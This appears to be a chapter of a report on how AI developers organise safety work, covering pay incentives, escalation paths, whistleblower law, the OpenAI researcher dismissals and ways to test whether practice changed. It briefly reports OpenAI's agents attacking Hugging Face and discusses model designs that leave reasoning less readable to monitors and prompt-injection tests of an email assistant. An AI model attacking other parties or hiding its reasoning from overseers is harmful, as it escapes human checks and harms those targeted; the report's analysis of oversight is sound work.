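The two accounts can both be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders in the field, who were likely to work at companies that took privacy seriously. An officer can also influence strategy without meeting the engineer who decides how long to keep a log. Waldman's interviews can't show how common the gap is, but they are better evidence about design, because designers know what they considered. If the head of policy at the email company reports that safety is part of every design decision, somebody should ask Joan when safety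 last changed one of her design decisions.

### Checks on AI products under short schedules

AI developers have been trying checklists for some years. In *Co-Designing Checklists* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design one for fairness. The practitioners thought a checklist could formalize improvised efforts and support individuals who were raising concerns alone. They also wanted it to fit their existing work and prompt discussion, because people would be tempted to tick off yes-or-no questions and move on. The study did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. It also predates the current general-purpose models and the speed at which companies release them.

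Fairness testing has become more routine since then, but Deng and colleagues describe firms in regulated fields such as finance that formally required it without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Documentation also falls behind when teams change their models quickly. Most public evidence on frontier developers' release reviews is about how many days the testers had. Companies rarely publish how often a review delayed or changed a release, which would be more informative.

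Frequent releases limit how many products a tester can cover. One round of attacks on the email assistant takes Sam 40 hours. If the company releases a version every two weeks, he can handle two products. If it moves to weekly releases, he can handle only one, and the other has to wait, launch untested or get a waiver. The company could hire another tester, automate some of the attacks or release less often. If it does none of these, it will end up testing less by default.

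A better approach is to decide in advance which releases need the full test. A new model would need it, as would any change that lets the assistant read or do something new. A change to a button's colour would need only the overnight run of old attacks. The head of safety should write this rule and check a few of the releases classed as small each month to confirm that they were. She should also count the full tests the rule will require next quarter and check whether her testers have enough hours for them. If they don't, the executives can add testers or move launch dates before anyone announces them.

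## Rewarding safety work and protecting those who object

Joan can produce the test record a launch gate requires without looking hard for faults. If her bonus and next promotion depend on features reaching customers on time, she has a reason to do only the testing needed to pass the gate, and to keep quiet about a fault that nobody else has noticed.

Many companies seem to reward people in this way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* draws on interviews with 24 people who worked on responsible AI. Interviewees reported that their employers measured them on productivity and revenue and placed little value on preventing harm. The article sorts practices into much the same three stages as Rakova and colleagues' study and may share interviews with it, so the two may not be independent evidence.

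### Why a larger launch bonus can reduce safety work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee with several tasks decides how to divide her effort as well as how hard to work, so a bonus for one task affects the others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't measure.

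Suppose Joan puts effort s into shipping features and effort h into safety. Each unit of shipping effort brings her a reward of a, and each unit of safety effort brings her b, counting praise and her own satisfaction as well as money. The burden of this effort on her is ½(s² + h²) + 0.5sh. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The term 0.5sh reflects that the two tasks compete for her time and attention, so safety work is harder when she is busy shipping.

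Joan chooses s and h to maximise her reward minus her cost, which is as + bh − ½(s² + h²) − 0.5sh.

1. A little more shipping effort costs her s + 0.5h per unit. She keeps adding effort until this equals the reward, so a = s + 0.5h.
2. The same reasoning for safety gives b = h + 0.5s, or h = b − 0.5s.
3. Substituting this into the equation for a gives a = 0.75s + 0.5b, so s = (a − 0.5b)/0.75.
4. Solving for h in the same way gives h = (b − 0.5a)/0.75.

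Raising the shipping reward a lowers safety effort, because a is subtracted in the formula for it. With rewards of 1.0 for shipping and 0.6 for safety, shipping effort s is 0.93 and safety effort h is 0.13. If the company raises the shipping reward to 1.2, h falls to zero, even though Joan cares about customers' mail as much as before and the reward for safety hasn't changed. She now puts 1.2 units of effort into shipping, so even the first bit of safety work adds a burden of 0.6 per unit, which equals its reward.

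| Reward for shipping | Reward for safety | Shipping effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Raising the safety reward to 0.8 works best in this table, but it requires the company to measure safety effort. Although Joan's manager can count the features she ships, he can't easily tell whether she spent an afternoon thinking like an attacker or repeating old tests. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable one, sometimes to the point of paying a fixed salary. This assumes people will do some useful work without a bonus, as most engineers do.

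The result also assumes that shipping makes safety work harder, which the term 0.5sh represents. Without that term, the launch reward would have no effect on safety effort. If shipping instead made safety work easier, for example because one automated test served both purposes, a larger launch reward would increase safety effort. Better tools can therefore increase safety effort without any change in pay.

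Holmström and Milgrom also suggested grouping tasks by how easily an employer can measure them, so that one employee does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest on a fixed salary. This is an argument for leaving the attacks on the email assistant to Sam, in the central team, instead of adding them to Joan's job. Separating tasks this way doesn't work for safety decisions that are part of building the product, such as what the assistant can access.

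The numbers are only an illustration, and a real engineer would probably not stop safety work altogether. But a company that raises its launch bonuses should expect its engineers to do less safety work, even if it keeps its safety rewards the same.

### Changing the rewards

Managers can respond by setting safety targets, but only for things they can count. If Joan's bonus depends on running 500 attacks, she can run 500 easy ones. The documentation targets that Deng and colleagues found at some companies have a similar weakness, because a well-written evaluation can still miss the main danger. A target based on actual harm avoids this problem, but meeting it depends partly on luck. If one team in 20 has a serious leak each year, the other 19 collect the bonus, including the careless ones. Targets work better for narrow duties, such as repairing a known fault within ten days.

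A team-wide bonus encourages people to help each other, but it gives each of them only a small share of what their own work earns. Suppose six people on the email team will split $60,000 equally if the assistant passes an outside test. Extra work by Joan would raise the chance of passing by five percentage points, which is worth $3,000 to the team but only $500 to her. If the work also creates a 20% risk of losing her $5,000 personal launch bonus, it costs her $1,000 on average, so she would earn more on average by not doing it.

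The company can weaken launch rewards without having to measure safety. It could stop paying engineers for meeting a particular launch date and instead reward them for how a feature performs over its first six months, including the faults customers find. This would slow shipping. In the table, cutting the launch reward from 1.0 to 0.8 doubles safety effort but reduces shipping effort by more than a quarter. Competitors that pay more for speed may also hire some of the engineers.

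Protected time for safety work removes other duties instead of adding a reward. OpenAI did this on a large scale after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The executive who reassigned them, Thibault Sottiaux, oversees product development, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. It is a good sign when the person who gives up the engineers is also responsible for shipping. A smaller arrangement, such as a safety day every Thursday, will probably lapse in the week before a launch unless the launch is also postponed.

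Promotion has an advantage over a bonus formula because a committee can use its judgement. Joan could describe two occasions when her safety work changed a product, and the head of safety could comment. The company should also count a cancelled feature as an achievement if there was a good reason to cancel it. Committees tend to remember dramatic rescues, so they will have to look for quieter work, like the designer's decision to stop the assistant replying to every recipient. Staff will judge the criteria by who gets promoted, so new wording won't persuade anyone if the last three promotions went to people who launched on time with warnings still open.

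A reasonable company would start by weakening rewards for meeting launch dates, protecting hours for safety work and counting that work in promotion cases. It would reserve numerical targets for small, well-defined jobs. This judgement rests on the model and on experience in other fields, since nobody seems to have compared these remedies at AI developers.

### Security and safety in executives' pay

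Executives set the launch dates that everyone else works to, so their incentives matter more than other employees'. Microsoft changed the incentives of both groups after the 2023 theft of government email. In May 2024 it said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus. In August Microsoft told all its staff that security would be a core priority in their performance reviews, which affect promotions, raises and bonuses.

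The amounts were modest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 to reflect his responsibility for security. Microsoft's proxy statement that year shows he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, so the reduction equalled about 7% of what he received. No public study shows whether any of these changes made Microsoft's engineers more careful. A review question that every employee must answer can easily become a paragraph that people copy from last year, as happened with gender policy at the World Food Programme.

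Oil companies have linked pay to safety for longer than AI companies have, and their experience shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation (2007) found that the refinery's bonus plan had measured safety by the rate of recordable injuries. That rate was unusually low in the year before the explosion, but it mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts, which depend little on whether a refinery maintains the equipment that prevents explosions.

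In April 2010, 11 people died on Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean. Nine of them were Transocean employees. The company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistics, and its executives received bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, the executives donated the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The statistics could have been accurate, because one disaster barely changes a count of incidents.

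Linking pay to the number of reported injuries also gives people a reason not to report them. The New York Times reported in July 2010 that consultants who surveyed Transocean's workers shortly before the disaster found that many entered fake data in a hazard-tracking system, and that some feared reprisals for reporting real hazards. The survey does not establish that bonuses were the reason. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed for a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment to hide or play down injuries.

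There is little direct evidence on how pay affects safety reporting. When GAO reviewed safety incentives in 2012, it found only two studies of their effect on reporting, and neither found a relationship. Experts still told GAO that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reports. This danger is plausible and easy to avoid, so an AI developer should not pay executives for a low number of reported incidents. It could instead pay them for repairing reported faults on time and for good results in surprise tests by outsiders. It could also defer part of their pay for several years and cancel it if they are found to have concealed a hazard.

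### Shares and stock-market listings

At an AI developer, an employee's shares may matter more to her than any launch bonus. Suppose Joan owns $2 million in shares, and a release would raise their value by 10%, or $200,000. The release also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt the company, which gives her an expected loss of $20,000. Her shares can't fall below zero, so her financial calculation is the same whether the accident would hurt ten outsiders or ten thousand.

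Shares give employees a reason to care about the company's future after a launch, which a bonus for shipping on time does not. But Joan's own work has almost no effect on the share price, so the incentive is probably stronger for the executives who decide what to release.

A planned stock market listing can make delays more expensive. TheWrap reported that Anthropic was expected to begin trading on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI had ruled out listing that year, citing safety concerns. The Indian Express notes that additional security could slow development and complicate both companies' plans for share offerings. In the opinion of Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" under such tense competition. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

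People who hold shares can also lose money if they leave and speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity in 2024 so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to disparage it. A developer can avoid this problem by promising that people keep the shares they have earned, whatever they lawfully say about the company. If it investigates someone who has recently raised an objection, it should also let their shares keep accruing during the investigation.

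### An escalation path that requires an answer

Some employees at OpenAI took their warnings to senior leaders, but that access was evidently not enough. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The Indian Express reports that others had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

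A useful escalation path therefore has to oblige someone to answer, by a date. Here is one for the email assistant.

1. Joan writes down the hazard, her evidence and the change she wants. Half a page is enough. She sends it to her manager and to a log that the head of safety can read.
2. Her manager has two working days to accept the objection, reject it with written reasons or pass it up. If he doesn't answer, it goes up automatically.
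3. The head of safety has three working days to give a written answer. She can hold the launch while she considers it.
4. If Joan or the product manager disputes the answer, the executive responsible for the final judgement hears both of them and writes a decision within two working days.
5. If Joan or the head of safety still objects, an independent director receives the file, including Joan's own words, and answers within five working days.

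The whole path takes at most 12 working days. That is too slow for a fault found just before launch, so in the final week each deadline becomes one working day. In an emergency, the engineer on duty can switch the feature off first and justify the decision afterwards.

Joan should be able to take an objection straight to the head of safety if it concerns her manager or she fears his reaction. She should also be able to report anonymously through an outside firm that passes reports to the board, although on a team of six, the details of a fault may reveal who found it.

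If an objection can put a launch on hold, executives may worry that anyone could delay any launch. The hold should therefore require specific evidence of serious harm, and the head of safety can lift it as soon as she has read the objection and found it weak. Many objections will be wrong, or the manager will already have considered them, and he can answer these well in half an hour. An employee who has lost the argument at every level should accept that the launch will go ahead, unless it would break the law, and nobody should punish her for having been wrong.

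Punishment can be hard to recognise, because a manager can give an objector dull assignments or a slightly lower rating. Someone outside the objector's management chain should compare her pay, rating and duties before the objection with those six and 12 months later. If the company wants to dismiss her within that year, an independent director should first review the evidence, and the company should give her its reasons in writing.

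### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this, and believe or suspect that their safety work was the real reason.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three researchers had warned colleagues that new designs could make reasoning models more capable but leave fewer of their intermediate steps readable. People can check those steps for signs that a model is about to misbehave.

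Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, then helped write a similar proposal in August. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the new proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI had also approved an investigation by METR into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR. Greenblatt was also working on that investigation, under contract to METR.

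On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later in simultaneous meetings.

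The researchers published a letter on 8 October in which they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that unclear rules would weaken outside scrutiny. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but did not say what he had done. He said that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

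Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, according to Financial Express. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

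OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also described a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter covered. They said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

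The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, which rule it thinks each of them broke, whether anything confidential reached an outsider, or who spoke to The Information. OpenAI also hasn't explained the further breach of trust it alleges. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy, but it means outsiders can't check the most serious accusation.

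Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the reported reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person. That may be true, but an investigation of three people can also find three different problems, and a company might hold simultaneous meetings simply to stop colleagues warning each other. OpenAI also had grounds to worry about its secrets. On 13 October, US authorities said they had charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express.

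OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. All five people had worked on safety at some point. This looks bad, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know how many other employees OpenAI has dismissed for leaks and how it treated similar conduct by people who had not raised concerns.

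Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. Constantin reports that the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, though such a letter can't compel a company to reply. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims about how the company secured and monitored its tests, so a ruling on them would not settle why it dismissed the researchers.

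Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but it has not withdrawn entirely. On the day of California's lawsuit, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

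Apollo's terms also limit what the public can learn from staff. Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore warn Apollo about a hazard, but readers of the report may learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

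Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, employees need to know which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations. Anthropic has given its staff a clearer rule. They should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. A company could add a list of approved messaging channels and name someone who must answer "May I send this?" in writing within a working day. This would also strengthen its case against an employee who ignored the answer.

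### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem.

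Journalists and outside assessors are not on this list. The three researchers' warnings to their managers might therefore qualify if the researchers reasonably believed the danger was serious enough, but conversations with Greenblatt probably would not. In court, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons, which could include an actual breach of confidentiality rules.

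SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform directors at least quarterly. Monthly updates are useful in a long investigation but too slow for Joan, whose product launches on Thursday.

The law may not cover Joan. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. Sam would have a better claim than an engineer who mostly builds features. A written safety duty could strengthen Joan's claim, so the register of duties may affect who has legal protection. If the company has told the public that safety is everyone's job, it might also find it awkward to argue in court that safety was not part of Joan's job.

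California's older whistleblower law would probably help her more if she were reporting a leak of customers' mail. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. It does not cover employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law.

American federal law has a similar gap. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include false statements about safety in a prospectus. The Dodd–Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but only to people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither was written to protect an engineer who warns that a lawful model is too dangerous to release. Senators proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to cover such warnings.

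In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. The rules extend to contractors and former staff, but probably not to an engineer in San Francisco. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Someone who goes to the press is protected only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or no one acted on an earlier report.

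American protection for employees could also change. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that would override much of SB 53, California's AI safety law. Anthropic had been promoting the bill privately but has said it will rewrite that part, and it is uncertain how such a bill would affect SB 53's protection for employees. Even under the present law, an employee who wins her case may get her job or some money back years after the release she objected to.

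## Testing whether practice has changed

A year after reassigning safety duties, a company can check whether the change worked by comparing what its teams do now with the baseline it recorded beforehand. It needs evidence that renaming teams or roles alone couldn't produce.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how easily a company can produce them just by changing labels, with the easiest first. The order is a judgement, and a determined manager can make any of the six look better without changing practice.

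| Evidence | How to improve it without making anyone safer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles and training | Add "safety" to titles; have staff click through a course | Ask people what they did differently last week |
| Documents and tickets | Copy the last release's report; open a ticket for every routine check | Read a random sample and look for a consequence |
| Staff hours and computing power | Book ordinary debugging as safety work; count computing power that nobody used | Compare timesheets and usage logs with what the work produced |
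| Findings that altered a design | Leave easy faults for the testers to find; count trivial changes | Have someone outside the team judge how serious each fault was |
| Releases delayed or stopped | Blame safety for a delay with another cause; cancel a product nobody wanted | Look for a dated launch plan and the objection that changed it |
| Harm after release | Look less hard; define incidents narrowly | Keep the method of looking the same; ask customers and outside researchers |

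Staff hours and computing power cost money to provide, so they are better evidence of changed practice than job titles. But people can still dispute a pledge of computing power if nobody specified when it was due, as they did with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Harm is the hardest of the six to change by relabelling alone, but it may be the least informative over a year or two. If each product has a one in 20 chance of a serious leak each year, a company with five products should expect one leak every four years, so a year without a leak proves very little. Better monitoring can also raise the number of recorded harms while customers are getting safer.

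The number of findings that altered a design can fall because designs were safer to begin with. If Joan, the engineer on the email assistant, starts designing features more safely, Sam will find fewer faults when he attacks them. An evaluator should therefore also look for changes that designers made before testing.

The table leaves out staff opinion because people can be sincerely wrong about whether practice has changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though the two figures measure different things. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because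 one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A survey asking engineers whether safety is "now part of everything we do" would have the same two weaknesses.

### A procedure for insiders

1. Before the change, write down what should be different in a year and what result would count as failure. "Product engineers will find faults that alter launches" can turn out to be false. "A stronger safety culture" probably can't.
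2. Give the evaluation to someone who neither ordered the change nor lost a department because of it. Internal audit is a good choice if the company has it. She needs access to code, test records and chat messages.
3. If the teams can move in stages, draw lots for the order.
4. Repeat the baseline exercise after six months and again after 18, choosing releases in the same way as before. The later round matters more, since duties often lapse when managers set a new budget.
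5. Draw a random sample of release decisions and check them against records.
6. Plant known faults and record how far each one gets.
7. Compare harm before and after, and be ready to conclude nothing from it.
8. Send the results to the board with any objections from the teams. The executive who ordered the change should reply in writing, saying what he will keep and what he will reverse.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 need some explanation.

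### Moving teams at different times

Suppose the company has 12 product teams. It picks six at random and moves safety duties into them in January, leaving the other six as they are until July. For half a year, the evaluator can compare the change in those six teams with the change in the others. Anything that affects all 12, such as a better underlying model or a scandal at a competitor, cancels out in the comparison.

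Drawing lots matters because managers who already care about safety would otherwise volunteer first, and the effects of their enthusiasm would be mistaken for effects of the reassignment. Kalev and colleagues had to work around this problem in their study of diversity programmes, but an AI company that controls its own timetable can avoid it simply by drawing lots.

Comparison with the waiting teams can still mislead the evaluator. If the central team's specialists leave to join the first six teams, the other six may get less help than before, which would worsen their results and make the reassignment look better than it is. The company should keep their service at its old level or, failing that, record how many hours they lost. An engineer on a waiting team may also copy the new tests from a friend, which would make the reassignment look worse than it is. The comparison period is also short,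 at six months, because no comparison group remains from July.

### Checking decisions against records

For this audit, the evaluator draws 30 release decisions at random from all those made in the period, including small updates and waivers, and works out what each approver knew at the time. Many document systems record who opened a file and when. If the head of safety approved a release at 9:02 and first opened the test report at 9:40, the signed form is very weak evidence that the approval was informed. The head of safety may have had a thorough briefing by phone, so the evaluator should ask, but only after looking at the records.

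If the evaluator checks thirty decisions and finds them all clean, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about one in ten of the others are bad, but they can't conclude that none are. The reasoning is the same as for Sam's test attacks.

When METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the most useful for judging practice, because staff wrote most of them for their own purposes, but staff who expect another audit may write more carefully.

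### Planting known faults

An evaluator can't tell from ordinary records how many faults a team missed, but she can if she planted the faults herself. In the email case, she might weaken the filter in a test copy of the assistant so that one old trick works again, then see whether the team finds the fault.

Suppose she plants 20 faults over three months. The teams notice 14 of them, report 11 to someone who can act, and repair six before the planned launch. A quarterly report that counted only the 11 tickets would look respectable, but it would leave out the five reported faults that weren't repaired in time. The company has a bigger problem with how managers act on test results than with the testing itself.

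Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the teams found 35 real faults in the same three months, and real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones, then those 35 are 70% of a total of 50, and 15 are still in the products. The true number remaining is probably higher, since the evaluator can plant only the kinds of fault that people have already thought of. The 70% is also uncertain because the evaluator planted only 20 faults, and its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

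Security agencies test people this way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that a count of completed screenings would not have shown.

The evaluator can also test whether people read the paperwork. She could put a failed result on page nine of a test report and see whether the person approving the release mentions it.

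This design can do damage if the company is careless. The evaluator should plant faults only in copies that the launch system will refuse to release, and two people should hold the list of planted items in case one is away. If the planted item is a false alarm about a dangerous ability, one of them must be ready to stop the exercise before somebody calls a regulator. Staff should know that such exercises happen, though not when, and managers should keep the results out of individual performance reviews. Otherwise people will spend their time hunting for planted faults instead of real ones.

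### A comparison of 400 launches

In a comparison between teams, an evaluator could count a launch as altered if a safety finding changed the product, its settings or its date. Two people would classify each launch without knowing which team it came from or whether it happened before or after the change being evaluated.

| Launches altered by a finding | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
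| Reassigned teams | 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 | +8 points |
| Other teams | 11 of 100 | 16 of 100 | +5 points |

Safety tickets in the reassigned teams tripled over the same period, and findings altered nearly twice as many launches as before. Altered launches also rose in teams where nothing had changed, perhaps because the newest model had more faults to find, so these two figures alone would overstate the effect of the reassignment. The share of launches altered rose by 8 percentage points in the reassigned teams and by 5 in the unchanged teams, a net gain of 3 percentage points.

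To estimate how much of those 3 points could be due to chance, the evaluator adds the variances of all four figures. The variance of a proportion p among n launches is p(1 − p)/n.

1. The four variances are 0.10 × 0.90/100 = 0.000900, 0.18 × 0.82/100 = 0.001476, 0.11 × 0.89/100 = 0.000979 and 0.16 × 0.84/100 = 0.001344.
2. They add up to 0.004699.
3. The square root of that sum, the standard error, is 0.0685, or about 6.9 points.
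4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 13 points.

The interval therefore runs from about −10 to +16, so the reassignment may have helped a lot, had no effect, or done some harm. Reporting these figures as proof of failure would be as wrong as reporting the tripled tickets as proof of success.

The evaluator could have predicted this before starting. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true effect of 8 points. Each of the four groups then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × S / 0.08² launches, where 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power and S is the sum of the four values of p(1 − p), here 0.4699. This gives 7.84 × 0.4699 / 0.0064, or about 580 launches in each group and 2,300 in all. With only 100 in each group, the chance of detecting an 8-point effect is about one in five.

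Few developers launch often enough for this test. A developer that releases four large models a year could never collect enough launches. A company with 20 products that releases each one every two weeks makes 520 launches a year. If half its products were in reassigned teams, it would still need more than two years of records from before the change and more than two years from after it. It may well reorganise again in that time, as OpenAI did about five months after hiring its last head of Preparedness.

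Even 580 launches per group is too low, because the formula assumes that launches are independent, and a team that is careful with one launch tends to be careful with the others. If each team contributes ten launches to a group and the correlation between launches by the same team is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,100 per group. Counting launches also gives a fix to a button the same weight as a new model.

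Tests with planted faults can use smaller samples, but only to detect large effects. If teams caught 16 of 40 planted faults before the change and 28 of 40 after it, the gain would be 30 percentage points, give or take 21.

### What tracing single cases adds

A company with too few launches for statistical analysis can still review them individually. In the example, the evaluator could assess whether each of the 18 launches altered in the reassigned teams would have gone differently under the old arrangement.

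Suppose that in nine of the launches, the specialist found the fault with the same tests she had run for the central team. In three others, the change was trivial. In the remaining six, a product engineer who had never tested for misuse before found the fault. The evaluator then runs the central team's old tests on the saved versions of those six products, and they catch two of the faults. That leaves four launches where the new arrangement seems to have made a difference, and the evaluator can describe how in each case. One may have changed because an engineer objected in a planning meeting that no central reviewer used to attend.

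Four cases are too few to estimate an average, and they don't show whether fewer customers lost mail. The evaluator could also have convinced herself of a wrong explanation. A second person should therefore classify the cases separately, and both should sample the 82 launches that no finding altered, looking for warnings that somebody overruled. Tracing gives good evidence that the reassignment had an effect in a few cases, in ways a manager can try to repeat, while the comparison of 400 launches could not establish that it had any effect.

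If after 18 months nothing a product engineer found has changed a launch, and the engineers missed most of the planted faults, that is enough to conclude that practice has barely changed, without data from 2,300 launches.

Companies have little published research to copy. Deng and colleagues call on researchers to stop cataloguing known problems and start evaluating remedies inside real workflows.

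### A shorter procedure for outsiders

A journalist, a customer or an investor can't plant faults or read the chat messages, but can still do the following.

1. Write down what the company said would change, and the date.
2. Compare documents from before and after that date, such as safety frameworks and release reports. Look for who decides, how long testers had and what a finding changed.
3. Ask how many releases safety findings altered or delayed, and out of how many. If the company answers with a headcount, it hasn't answered.
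4. Ask for one case in enough detail to check, and confirm it with somebody the company doesn't pay.
5. Test the product where possible. Anyone can send an email assistant the same hidden instructions every six months.
6. Claim no more than the evidence supports. A company that has published only an organisation chart has shown a change of names.

Outsiders can test a company's products without its cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that were done without company involvement. But testers can't tell from a better result who did the work, or whether a newer model resists only the tricks that worked on older models.

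### What ratings observe and what they infer

Public ratings let outsiders partly test whether practice has changed. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of experts graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades vary a good deal by domain, according to the institute's summary.

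| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

The companies did best at sharing information, which is also what an outside panel can judge most directly. The panel can read a company's publications and questionnaire answers, but it mostly has to infer from these how the company's teams behave day to day. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before a release. OpenAI named several testers and said it had given them early versions of its o3 model. Readers can check that with the testers, but the answer doesn't show whether the results changed the release.

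According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel put OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026 because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. This suggests that OpenAI tests more, but it doesn't show whether the company acts on the results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

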